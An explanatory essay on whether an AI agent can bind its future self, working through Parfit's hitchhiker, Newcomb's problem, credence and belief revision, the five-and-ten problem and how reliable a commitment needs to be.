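# Whether an AI can bind its future self

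## What a precommitment is and why it seems to need certainty

A precommitment is something an agent does now to settle what it will choose later. For example, a person might sign a contract or lock a phone in a safe with a timer. Economists and philosophers have studied precommitment since at least the 1950s, mostly in people. Precommitment by artificial agents is a newer question. Their later behavior depends on code that others can inspect and that the agents may be able to change.

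A common example is Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is stranded in the desert without money. A driver stops and offers a ride to town for $1,000, payable on arrival. He can't enforce payment, but he is very good at predicting what others will do, and he will give the ride only if he predicts that the agent will pay. Once in town, the agent has already been rescued and gains nothing by paying. If the agent would therefore refuse to pay, the driver predicts this and leaves the agent in the desert.

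In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) told a milder story, in which he offers a "great reward" and, if left behind, spends only one night in the open. He supposes that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away, and that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Later writers added the $1,000 and the threat of death. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat being left behind as equivalent to losing $1,000,000 and have the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy.

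Parfit also considers whether he could simply decide to keep the promise, since deciding to would be good for him. He answers that he can't, because he knows he will not pay once he is home, and "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." The earlier self, in the desert, would like to settle the matter, but knows that the later self, in town, will reconsider.

### Two reasons for departing from a plan

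A later self may abandon a plan because its preferences have changed. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to sail past the Sirens and get home, but he knows that while they sing he will want to steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that the same conflict can arise without an outside influence like the Sirens' song. His consumer spreads a fixed stock of goods over the coming years and weights each year's enjoyment by its distance from the present. These weights change as each year gets closer, so the plan that looked best at the start generally stops being the best.

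Suppose the consumer gives this year a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after that 0.4. Seen from 1956, enjoyment in 1957 counts 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as much as enjoyment in 1958. In 1957, it counts 1/0.5 = 2 times as much, so the consumer spends more that year than planned, although nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz proved that a consumer who keeps reconsidering will confirm the original plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25, which makes the ratio 2 in both years.

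According to Strotz, a consumer who foresees the conflict can do one of two things. He can choose only among the plans he will actually follow, or he can precommit, either by making the later act irrevocable or by setting up a penalty for his future self if it misbehaves. These are the two main methods of precommitment. The first, restriction-based precommitment, removes or blocks the later option, as the ropes do. The second, regret-based precommitment, leaves the option open but ensures that the later self would lose by taking it and can foresee this. An agent that uses neither method and merely decides now what it will do later has made a resolution.

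The hitchhiker has a different problem. Its preferences stay the same in the desert and in town. It likes a free rescue best, a rescue for $1,000 second, and being left to die least. But its situation changes. Once it reaches town, it can no longer be left to die, and only the $1,000 is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* draws a similar distinction between problematic preference structures and challenging choice situations.

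The difference matters to anyone who wants to build a reliable agent. Engineers could give a machine perfectly stable preferences and a constant discount rate, which would prevent the problems Strotz's consumer had, but the driver would still leave it in the desert. Clearer thinking wouldn't help either, because the later self in town is not confused about anything. Ulysses can justify overruling his later self because it will be temporarily out of its mind, but the hitchhiker can't use that reason to overrule his later self at the cash machine.

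In both stories the agent binds itself to control what its later self will do. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was interested in how commitment affects other people. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to swerve. Commitment can also help people cooperate. *Precommitments*, an essay published on the discussion site LessWrong in 2026, quotes Schelling's remark that the right to be sued is "the power to make a promise", since nobody lends to a person who can't be sued. Parfit named a case after Schelling in which an armed robber orders a householder to open a safe. The householder would almost certainly do best to make himself very irrational, presumably because threats don't work on someone who no longer responds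 to them. These strategies work only if the other party knows about them. In LessWrong's reference entry on the subject, Chris_Leong therefore applies two separate tests to a pre-commitment made before a predictor: it wins the reward if the predictor can read it, and it binds the agent if the agent follows through. The hitchhiker has to pass the first test to leave the desert, and passes the second only in town.

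### Credence, causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem

The argument that true precommitment is impossible uses a few terms from the theory of rational belief and choice. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Conditionalization is the Bayesian rule for revising credences. After an agent learns evidence E, its new credence in a claim A is its old credence in A given E, or P(A and E) / P(E). For example, a driver might think that one stranded traveller in ten would pay. He then sees an honest face, which payers show him 99% of the time and non-payers 1% of the time. His new credence that this traveller will pay is 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009), or about 0.92.

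Causal decision theory is the view that a rational agent picks the act whose effects it expects to be best. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act *a* as a sum over all the ways *w* the world might be:

EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w* : *a*) × u(*w*)

Here u(*w*) is the value of *w* to the agent, and on the causal reading cr(*w* : *a*) is the agent's credence that *w* would come about if it did *a*. For the hitchhiker in town, every *w* that either act could bring about contains the rescue, so the two sums differ only by the $1,000, and the agent keeps the money. The main rival, evidential decision theory, replaces cr(*w* : *a*) with the credence in *w* conditional on *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this does not help here, because an agent that already knows it is in town gets no new evidence of its rescue from paying.

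The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty. A causal decision theorist takes both because the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. Agents who take both get about $11,000 on average, while those who take only the opaque box get about $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the problem has exactly the same structure as the hitchhiker's if the opaque box is made transparent too and the predictor fills it only for agents who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing both boxes full.

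Causal decision theorists can reply that an agent who follows their theory would use a device that bound it to take one box, provided the device took effect before the prediction, because binding itself then causes the money to be there. In the desert, it would likewise bind itself to pay. Strictly, the agent binds itself to a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every situation it may meet, which here includes "if the driver takes me to town, pay." This reply doesn't cover a case Meacham describes, in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, so nothing the agent does can cause her to predict anything else. But when the agent has time to bind itself, precommitment seems to give causal decision theory everything it lacked.

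According to Meacham, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend standard decision theory against several disastrous cases by arguing that only agents who cannot bind themselves do badly in them. The fault would then lie in that inability rather than in the theory. Meacham rejects the principle behind this defence. Whether or not he is right, the defence would be much less convincing if no rational agent could ever bind itself.

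### The argument from certainty

A true precommitment is one after which nothing is left for the later self to decide. The argument against it runs as follows.

1. A true precommitment leaves the later self nothing to decide.
2. If there is any chance that the later self will deviate, it still has something to decide.
3. So an agent that truly precommits must give the later act a credence of 1.
4. Conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1, whatever the agent learns.
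5. A rational agent should not hold an unrevisable credence about a contingent matter, that is, one that could turn out either way.
6. So no rational agent can truly precommit.

In the hitchhiker case, the argument starts from the claim that an agent with a 1% chance of walking past the cash machine will still decide, once it gets there, whether to pay. To rule this out, the agent in the desert would have to be so certain it will pay that nothing it learned on the road could change its mind. But whether it pays depends on many ordinary facts, including facts about its own workings, and it would be foolish to treat any of them as beyond doubt.

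Much of the argument depends on step 3, which moves from what the later self will do to what the earlier self believes about it. Parfit's remark does not support that step. He holds that an agent cannot decide to do what it *knows* it will not do, which does not rule out a decision to pay by an agent that thinks it will probably pay. Certainty would also be weak evidence that the earlier self had decided anything. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, distinguishes predicting that you will lose a match from deciding to throw it, though you expect to lose either way.

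In the terms of *Prediction and Decision*, someone who is sure they will pay only because they know their own habits has predicted that they will pay but has not decided to.

People do reason along these lines, though usually without the probability theory. In a May 2024 LessWrong exchange, *Is CDT with precommitment enough*, a user asked whether causal decision theory with precommitment was already enough to deal with the hitchhiker. One participant answered that humans mostly cannot precommit in the sense the theory needs. Someone who "precommits" today to washing the dishes tomorrow will still have to decide tomorrow whether to do it, and yesterday's commitment will then be only a recommendation. The participant made an exception for physical restrictions, such as the phone in the safe, and added that the power to make arbitrary true precommitments would be dangerous because the agent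 could not change course even if unexpected information showed that it should. This answer includes the first two premises and the worry behind the fifth.

Another participant replied that humans can precommit, though imperfectly. People walking somewhere do not reconsider at every step, they get better at keeping to plans with practice, and their promises carry an unspoken exception for extreme surprises. The first participant still held that in decision theory, a decision means that the agent definitely does the thing, and probabilities apply only to the outcomes. The two disagree about whether precommitment comes in degrees. If it does, a small chance of deviation only weakens a commitment, and the argument fails at its second premise.

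The same doubt comes up about nuclear strategy. A leader may not intend to launch a first strike, but something in the next few hours could change their mind, and nobody can rearrange their own brain to reduce that chance to zero. The usual answer is that a public promise still lowers the chance, because it puts the leader's reputation at stake.

*Precommitments* accepts the argument's conclusion for humans but leaves it open for machines. On this account, humans can never precommit absolutely, whatever penalties they attach to changing their minds. They are what the philosopher David Gauthier calls "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but never with certainty. Fully transparent agents could make binding precommitments that humans cannot, and software is in principle easier to inspect than a brain. But transparency only helps an agent that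 is already bound to prove it. Parfit's hitchhiker is transparent, and he spends the night in the desert because the driver can see that he would keep the money.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* is more hopeful. It claims that people can make a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. As evidence, it offers the everyday example of people who get up early because they told themselves to, even when they do not feel like it in the morning. Many people stay in bed anyway, and the essay concedes that whether such a commitment would hold with a life at stake is an empirical question.

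### Four questions about any commitment

Whether or not the argument succeeds, calling an agent "committed" conveys very little unless we also know what act it is committed to, which later changes the commitment is meant to withstand, how reliably it withstands them, and who can undo it.

A precommitment needs to describe the promised act in terms the later self cannot reinterpret. *Precommitments* gives the example of two diners who object to paying for factory farming. Mary judges each dish on its merits, asking about suppliers and how her order will affect the restaurant's future purchases, so she has a chance to make an exception at every meal. Jane eats no animal products. Her rule is cruder and forbids some harmless meals, but she can always tell whether she has kept it. Similarly, a hitchhiker that undertakes to "treat the driver fairly" leaves itself room to make an exception at the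 cash machine, while one that undertakes to hand over $1,000 can easily tell whether it has done so.

Commitments also differ in what they must withstand. Ulysses's ropes hold him through a change of desire that ends with the song. The hitchhiker's desires don't change, but its commitment must still hold once it reaches town. A commitment may also have to deal with new information. Suppose the hitchhiker learns on arrival that the driver had sabotaged its car. Its commitment to pay might be meant to cover this discovery or to lapse because of it, and the driver would want to know which.

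Reliability is the probability that the later self does what the agent committed to. An agent that would pay the driver nine times in ten has a reliability of 0.9, however well the driver reads faces. His 99% accuracy, which is easy to confuse with reliability, measures only how well he predicts what the agent will do. Groups can sometimes be more reliable than individuals, which is why people depend on courts and central banks, though a court still depends on individual judges.

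In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since the man who orders them to tie him up later begs them to let him go. In the lines Strotz placed at the head of his paper, Ulysses settles this beforehand by telling the crew to answer any plea for release by tying him tighter. The arrangement depends on the crew, who hold the ropes and cannot hear the song because they have wax in their ears. An agent capable of self-modification (changing its own code, weights, goals or decision procedure) may have no one in the crew's role. Its later self can then undo the commitment whenever it sees reason to, unless someone else controls the changes or the earlier self has found a way to prevent them.

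## Whether the agent must be certain of what it will do

According to the argument from certainty, an agent binds itself only if it gives the later act a credence of 1, and no rational agent can do that because nothing could ever lower such a credence. It is true that conditionalization cannot lower a credence of 1. If P(A) = 1 and the agent learns some evidence E to which it had given a credence above zero, then P(A | E) = 1.

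1. P(not-A and E) can't be greater than P(not-A), which is 0, so P(A and E) = P(E).
2. The new credence in A is P(A and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.

The proof holds for any evidence E. If a hitchhiker starts with credence 1 that it will pay, it keeps that credence even after finding a bug in its payment code or hearing that the last hundred agents built like it all kept the money.

Unlike certainty, a credence of 0.999999 that the agent will pay can fall sharply in response to evidence. It amounts to odds of 999,999 to 1. If the agent finds evidence that is ten million times more likely if it will not pay than if it will, the odds become 999,999 to 10,000,000, and the credence falls to about 0.09.

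An agent can conditionalize on evidence E only when P(E) is above zero, as the philosopher Alan Hájek notes in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, so the rule gives no answer when the agent learns something to which it had given a credence of zero. A hitchhiker that was certain it would pay the $1,000, and then finds that it has left without paying, would have to divide by zero to update its beliefs.

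### Cromwell's rule

Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the principle that rational agents should reserve credences of 0 and 1 for claims that logic alone can settle. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the claim that the moon consists of green cheese. Someone who gives this a credence of 0 will keep it at 0 even if astronauts come back carrying cheese.

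Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar case in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, a 2008 LessWrong essay, by expressing credences as the logarithm of the odds. If the base-10 logarithm is multiplied by ten, a credence of 0.999999 becomes about 60. Evidence that is ten million times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true subtracts 70. That leaves −10, which is odds of 1 to 10, or the credence of 0.09 from before. A credence of 1 would be infinite on this scale, so no finite amount of evidence could move an agent to it or away from it.

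Some philosophers reject the rule. Regularity, a closely related rule, gives every possible claim a credence above zero. Hájek lists a dozen works that propose some version of regularity, but he disagrees with them. The usual counterexamples involve infinitely many possibilities. Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, mentions an endless series of fair coin tosses. The share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but it's possible that it never does. Levi calls this "almost" certainty, whereas absolute certainty would rule out that possibility. The hitchhiker has only two options, to pay or not to pay, so examples of this kind do little to justify its having a credence of 1.

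A more awkward problem is that the argument calls unrevisable credences about contingent matters irrational, but relies on a rule, conditionalization, that produces them every time an agent learns something. Reaber points out in *Rational Feedback* that the usual defences of conditionalization assume that whatever the agent learns gets a credence of 1. A driver who conditionalizes on having seen an honest face becomes permanently certain that he saw one, though he may have misjudged it in the glare. The argument's defenders can avoid this by using Jeffrey conditionalization, which lets experience raise the credence in "that was an honest face" to, say, 0.95 and adjusts the other credences to fit. A credence of 1 in paying can't change under this rule either, so the argument still works under it.

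### How an agent can give up a full belief

Conditionalization is only one model of how beliefs change. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published another, usually called AGM after their initials. An AGM agent accepts a claim, rejects it or suspends judgment, and has no credences. It treats any claim it accepts as simply true, but can still give the claim up later.

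Suppose the hitchhiker fully believes that its payment routine works and that it will pay if the routine works, and so believes that it will pay. It then finds itself on the bus home with the money. Adding "I did not pay" to its existing beliefs would create a contradiction, so it must first give up the belief that it pays. Because its other two beliefs together imply that it pays, it must also give up at least one of them. AGM theorists call this removal of beliefs contraction. AGM agents rank their beliefs by how entrenched they are, which roughly means how reluctant the agent would be to give them up. An agent that has read its own code many times but tested the routine only once will give up the belief that the routine works. Unlike the conditionalizing agent, which had to divide by zero when it made the same discovery, the AGM agent then adds "I did not pay" and works out what follows.

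In Levi's related theory, an agent's full beliefs determine what it regards as a serious possibility, and it should justify any change to them as it would justify a decision, by its goals in inquiry. His books describe two occasions for giving up a full belief, when the agent has run into a contradiction and when it wants to give a fair hearing to a hypothesis that its present beliefs rule out. Either way, it should lose as little valuable information as possible. Levi's agent can therefore be absolutely certain today that it will pay and stop being certain tomorrow.

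So an agent can be certain of something and still revise that belief later, and the argument does not prove that no rational agent could be certain of its later act. This helps the hitchhiker less than it seems to, because if it can stop being certain while on the road, its certainty does not settle what it will do in town. We have to look at something other than the agent's certainty to find out whether it is bound.

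### The belief and what produces the act

Two programs are in the hitchhiker's position. The first has a routine that sends the driver $1,000 as soon as the program reaches town, and no other part of the program can stop it. It also has a self-model, a part that forecasts the program's behavior. Programmers fitted the self-model to records of an older version that often kept the money, so the program assigns paying a credence of only 0.6. The second program's self-model assigns paying a credence of 1 because a programmer typed that number in. But when this program reaches town, it compares having $1,000 with not having it and keeps the money.

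The first program is bound to pay but unsure that it will, while the second is certain that it will pay but doesn't. A driver who could read both programs would pick up the first. Studying its own code would raise the first program's credence but wouldn't change whether it pays. Step 3 of the argument is wrong to require a credence of 1, because the earlier self's credence is not the same thing as the commitment's reliability. A well-informed agent will have a credence close to its reliability, but only because the credence is based on the facts about how the agent works.

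Step 2, the claim that any chance of deviation leaves the later self something to decide, is also doubtful. The agent might deviate by accident, because the cash machine is empty or its hardware fails. A hitchhiker could put the chance of such accidents at 1% and still have nothing to decide. The later self has something to decide only if there is a chance that it will reconsider and refuse.

Good reasoning doesn't justify certainty either. Hájek argues that a rational agent need not be sure that it is rational, let alone that it will be rational when it has to choose. Both are contingent, and its evidence will usually leave some doubt.

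### Can an agent have credences about a choice it is still making?

In the LessWrong exchange about precommitment, one participant held that probabilities apply to the outcomes of decisions but never to the decisions themselves. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued for a similar view in 1977. If he was right, an agent still deciding whether to pay has no credence, high or low, that it will pay.

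Spohn's simpler argument is that an agent has no use for a credence that it will do an act it is considering. To calculate the act's expected utility, the agent needs credences about what would happen if it did the act, but not about whether it will do it. Spohn concluded that it made no sense to attribute credences of the latter kind to anyone.

Spohn also had an argument about betting. Philosophers often measure credences by bets, so that someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Only the ratio of price to prize should matter. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with numbers in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* Suppose an agent prefers act B to act A by 4 units of utility, and someone offers it a ticket that pays out if it does A. If the ticket costs 10 and pays 15, the agent gains 5 by buying it and doing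 A, which outweighs its preference for B. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, the agent would gain only 2, so it turns the ticket down and does B. The ratio is 2/3 both times, so an agent with a definite credence in A should have treated the two tickets alike. The agent therefore seems to have no such credence.

Rabinowicz objects that this reasoning assumes the agent is certain to do A once it has bought the ticket. An agent that doubted this might refuse even the first ticket. Spohn can't assume that certainty, because he denies that the agent has any credences about its options. Rabinowicz then repairs the argument by pointing out that offering the ticket gives the agent a new reason to do A. This makes A more likely, so the agent's willingness to buy doesn't show how likely A was before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts the repaired argument, but takes it to show that bets are sometimes a bad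 way to measure credences. Hájek agrees. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake.

Rabinowicz describes a bet that would not interfere with the agent's choice. The agent agrees to a price for a ticket that pays 100 if it performs the act, without knowing whether it will have to buy the ticket or sell it. Suppose its credence that it will perform the act is 0.7. At a price of 60 it expects to lose 10 if it has to sell, and at 80 it expects to lose 10 if it has to buy. If it guards against the worst case, it will agree only to a price of 70, which reveals its credence. Because it doesn't know which side of the bet it will be on, the agreement gives it no extra reason to act either way. Rabinowicz admits that an agent would rarely be so completely uncertain about which side it will get.

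Levi reaches Spohn's conclusion by a different argument. Levi considers an agent that is choosing between *a* and *b* and strictly prefers *a*.

1. Someone offers the agent a ticket that pays out if it chooses *a*. Since the agent can buy the ticket and also choose *a*, it should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize.
2. If credences are fair betting rates, the agent's credence that it will choose *a* is therefore 1.
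3. It is now certain that it will not choose *b*, so *b* is no longer a serious possibility for it.
4. An act that is not a serious possibility is not an option, so the agent's only option is *a*.

Likewise, in every choice, acts not worth choosing would cease to be options before the agent could reject them, so the principles of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. Levi therefore forbids credences about the options an agent is choosing among. An agent can hold them without contradiction, but it can't use them to calculate expected utilities, which in his view makes them useless.

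Rabinowicz disputes the first step. A driver may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate towards the slow lorry in front if he is not sure that he will change lanes. Likewise, an agent may be willing to buy the ticket and choose *a* without being willing to buy the ticket whatever it goes on to do. Levi answers that the agent controls both parts of the combination, so such a doubt cannot arise. Hájek instead attacks the last step, because he may be certain that he will order red wine with dinner and still be able to order white.

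Hájek also thinks credences about one's options are useful. He describes a theory of Brian Skyrms's in which deliberation consists of changes in these credences. The agent starts undecided, raises its credence in the options that look better than average, recalculates, and repeats this until its credence in one option is virtually 1. Hájek also objects that on Spohn's and Levi's view, an agent's credences would vanish when it starts to deliberate and reappear when it stops, although it has learned nothing in between.

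Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, are less troubled by such gaps. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident that the butler did it until she found new evidence at lunch, and who is still thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and there is no new figure yet. They regard deliberation as the same kind of updating, about one's own future actions. They add that much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "credence", since the old 75% may still be stored somewhere in Marple's mind. In another paper, they note that some writers find the thesis that deliberation excludes prediction almost a platitude, while others find it clearly false.

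The betting arguments seem too weak to show that a deliberating agent has no credences about its options. But the agent still shouldn't treat a forecast of its choice as a reason for making it.

### Treating a later act as settled

The dispute is about acts that an agent is choosing among now, whereas a precommitment concerns an act that comes later. Levi lets an agent have credences about its own later choices, because they are not yet among its options, and it can forecast them as it would forecast someone else's. Spohn was at first inclined to rule these credences out too, but Rabinowicz reports that by 1999 he had changed his mind. (Spohn later defended taking one box in Newcomb's problem, on the ground that the agent can decide early.)

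An agent can hardly plan ahead without credences about its own future actions. Rabinowicz describes a game with two players, X and Y. If X stops at once, both get 9. If X continues and Y stops, both get 0. If Y continues too, X moves again, and both get 10 if he goes up and 0 if he goes down. X should continue at the start only if he expects Y to continue and himself to go up. If he is sure that Y will continue, his credence that he will go up must be above 0.9.

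On Levi's view, an agent that can give an act any probability is not now choosing whether to do it. So when the hitchhiker in the desert gives paying a credence of 0.9, it is forecasting the payment rather than choosing it, and the same would be true at 0.3. Step 3 requires a probability of exactly 1, but nothing in Levi's or Spohn's reasoning supports that requirement.

An agent can forecast an act that its later self will still have to choose. The hitchhiker, like the driver, can forecast that it will probably refuse to pay, but it will still have to decide when it gets to town. Spohn's 1977 paper explains that when he says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he means that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing them would be best, such as being offered 1,000 marks to do it. On this reading, the hitchhiker's credence that it will pay should be close to zero,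 because once it is in town, paying is never best for an agent that wants to keep its money. To have a higher credence, it must change either the situation or the way its later self chooses.

### The five-and-ten problem

Certainty about its own act can also damage an agent's reasoning. The standard illustration, the five-and-ten problem, comes from research on agents that choose by proving theorems about their own programs. An agent can take and keep either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program and the rules of the situation, and it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*." It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise it takes the $10.

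This design looks sensible, and the agent should end up with $10. But suppose the agent proves that it will take the $5.

1. It follows that "I take the $10" is false.
2. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q may be.
3. The agent can therefore prove "if I take the $10, I get $0."
4. It can also prove "if I take the $5, I get $5."
5. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.

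Everything the agent proved is true, including the absurd statement about the $10, because the agent never takes the $10. So it will not discover a mistake by checking its predictions against what happens.

It may seem that a well-designed agent would never prove that it will take the $5 in the first place. Unfortunately, it can, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", the theorem says, then it can prove S. Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." Suppose there is a proof of S. Then the agent finds it, provided it searches for long enough, and takes the $5. This makes S true, since the agent gets the $5 it took and never takes the $10. The agent can go through this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if there is a proof of S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem,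 it can prove S, and it takes the $5. (The same theorem limits what an agent can prove about its successors.)

Agents that use credences can have a similar problem. An evidential decision theorist evaluates each act using credences conditional on that act, so if it is certain that it will not take the $10, it has to divide by zero to calculate the value of taking it. A causal decision theorist avoids this if its model specifies the effects of taking the $10 independently of those conditional credences.

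Suppose the hitchhiker chooses by proofs in the same way and, once in town, proves that it will pay. It can then prove that it would lose a million dollars if it kept the money, so it pays. But if it had proved that it would keep the money, it could have proved just as easily that paying would ruin it. In either case, the hitchhiker's certainty that it will do something would lead it to do it, for a reason that has nothing to do with the driver or the money.

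One of several repairs researchers have suggested is a rule that if the agent ever proves it will not do some act, it immediately does that act. If the agent's proofs are sound, it will never find such a proof, because finding one would make the conclusion false. Such an agent can't use the proofs it relies on to work out its own choice in advance. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests more broadly that it will not always be possible to predict what free agents do, even with full information about them and no randomness in how they decide.

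Another repair is to have the agent take every option with at least some very small probability, so that it never gives any of them a credence of 0. This makes the agent slightly less reliable, since the hitchhiker would occasionally keep the money for no reason. A third repair lets the agent be certain of what it will do but changes what it calculates. To value the $10, it imagines a copy of its own program, edited to take the $10 in this situation, and works out what the copy would get. The copy would get $10, whatever the agent has proved about itself.

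### Beliefs that make themselves true

In some cases, an agent's credence does help to produce the act. Reaber studies cases in which a belief affects whether it is true. For example, when you ask Laila on a date, she can tell from your manner whether you expect her to say yes, and this affects her answer. Reaber supposes that if your credence in a claim is *c*, the chance that the claim is true becomes *f*(*c*), and that you know both *c* and *f*. A rational credence then has to satisfy *f*(*c*) = *c*, because with any other credence you would know that the claim's chance of being true differed from your credence in it.

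Suppose the hitchhiker arranges its other plans around what it expects to do, so that expecting to pay makes paying easier. If its credence that it will pay is above one half, its chance of paying is 0.95. Otherwise, its chance is 0.05. Two credences satisfy Reaber's condition, 0.95 and 0.05, because each matches the agent's chance of paying when it holds that credence. A credence of 1 fails the condition, because the agent would know that its chance of paying was only 0.95. So even in this case, where the belief helps to produce the act, the agent doesn't need to be certain, and would be irrational if it were.

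An agent with the opposite temperament, which becomes careless when confident, has a worse problem. Suppose it pays with a chance of 0.1 if its credence that it will pay is above one half, and 0.9 otherwise. No credence satisfies the condition, so whatever the agent believes, it can see that it is wrong. Reaber points out that this can't happen if *f* is continuous, with no sudden jumps, because at least one credence then satisfies the condition. Real agents may have a continuous *f*, and so avoid the problem, because neither they nor anyone reading their minds can measure a credence exactly.

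When two credences satisfy the condition, the agent's evidence may not favour either. Reaber doubts that there is an informative rule of rationality for which one to hold. David Velleman, a philosopher who thinks that intentions are a kind of belief, comes close to saying that the agent may choose. Reaber tests this idea with a story in which the king of Mars takes you captive and makes you his adviser. Each morning you study a prisoner's case, the king reads your credence that the prisoner will die, and he has the prisoner executed with that probability, so every credence from 0 to 1 satisfies the condition. After enough mornings, you might stop making forecasts and start thinking of yourself as deciding who lives. Reaber leaves open whether you would be right.

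*Prediction and Decision* makes a similar claim about ordinary choices: people don't need evidence of their own reliability to form a view of what they will do. Until something shows them to be wrong, they may go straight from having reasons for an act to expecting to do it. This is of little use to Parfit's hitchhiker, who already knows that his reasons for paying will be gone by the time he reaches town. It is more useful to the hitchhiker with two possible credences, because if that agent decides in the desert to expect to pay, its expectation will probably come true. If the driver convinces this agent that it is the kind of traveller who pays, he raises its credence above one half, and his chance of getting the $1,000 rises from 0.05 to 0.95.

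## How reliable a commitment must be

A driver who raises a traveller's chance of paying him $1,000 from 0.05 to 0.95 has done more than he needed to. Suppose the trip costs him $200 in fuel and time, and he cares only about the money. If the traveller's chance of paying is *r*, the ride brings him $1,000 × *r* on average. He at least breaks even when *r* is 0.2 or more, so even a traveller with an 80% chance of keeping the money can get a ride out of the desert.

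A threat may need even less reliability. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if the defender retaliated. If the defender retaliates with probability *r*, the attacker can expect 10 − 100*r*, which is negative once *r* is above 0.1. So a defender can deter this attack even if it would probably back down. Deterring an attack worth 60 would require *r* to be above 0.6.

The driver can't observe *r* directly, so he acts on his credence that this traveller will pay. He reads faces well enough that payers are 99 times as likely as non-payers to look honest to him. To reach a credence of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) after seeing an honest face, he needs prior odds of only 1 to 396. He should therefore pick up honest-looking travellers even if only one traveller in 397 would pay.

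Low thresholds also give the traveller a reason to be less reliable than it could be. If it could set its own reliability and the driver could read the number exactly, its best choice would be 0.2. It would then pay $200 per ride on average, and the driver would gain nothing. Each side would therefore like to commit first. The driver might refuse anyone below 0.9, but he would have to bind himself to refuse a traveller at 0.5, even though taking it would earn him $300 on average.

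In Newcomb's problem, the threshold applies to the predictor's accuracy. Suppose she is right with probability *p* whatever the agent is disposed to do.

- An agent disposed to take only the opaque box gets $1,000,000 × *p* on average.
- An agent disposed to take both gets $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000.

In Newcomb's problem with the standard prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, one-boxers expect to win more than two-boxers when the predictor's accuracy, *p*, is above 0.5005. An agent would therefore gain by becoming a one-boxer even if the predictor were barely more accurate than a coin toss, provided it did so before she made her prediction.

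How reliable an agent's commitment must be depends on how the other party treats partial reliability. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers. If she predicts an agent's lapses with the same accuracy, each percentage point of reliability adds $9,790 to the agent's average winnings, so the agent should be as reliable as it can. If she instead filled the box for anyone more likely than not to leave the $1,000, 51% reliability would be enough.

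### Many temptations and many copies

A reliability of 0.999 is more than enough for any of these purposes. But some commitments, such as never revealing a secret key, are worthless after a single failure. If an agent resists each of 1,000 independent attempts to extract the key with probability 0.999, it resists all of them with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

| Reliability per temptation | 100 temptations | 1,000 temptations | 10,000 temptations |
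| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

To have a 99% chance of keeping the key through 1,000 attempts, the agent can fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. A single failure does less damage in the hitchhiker's case. If the agent takes 1,000 rides and pays for 999, one driver loses money and the others still get their $1,000.

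The table assumes that each temptation is independent of the others, which is doubtful for software. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that a deterministic decision algorithm gives the same output for the same input, wherever and whenever it runs. If an agent running such an algorithm resists a temptation once, it will resist every exact repetition. The figure of 0.999 then describes either the share of different temptations it resists or our uncertainty about what the code does.

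How reliably a group of copies keeps a commitment depends on whether their failures are correlated. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each guard a different key, and each has a 0.001 chance of leaking it. If the failures are independent, there is a 0.37 chance that no key leaks, and practically no chance that all of them do. But suppose the copies run the same deterministic code on the same input, and there is a 0.001 chance that this input exposes a flaw in the code. Then there is a 0.999 chance that no key leaks and a 0.001 chance that all 1,000 do. On average, one key leaks in both cases. Correlation helps if a single leak would be a disaster, and hurts if the owner could tolerate a few leaks but not the loss of every key.

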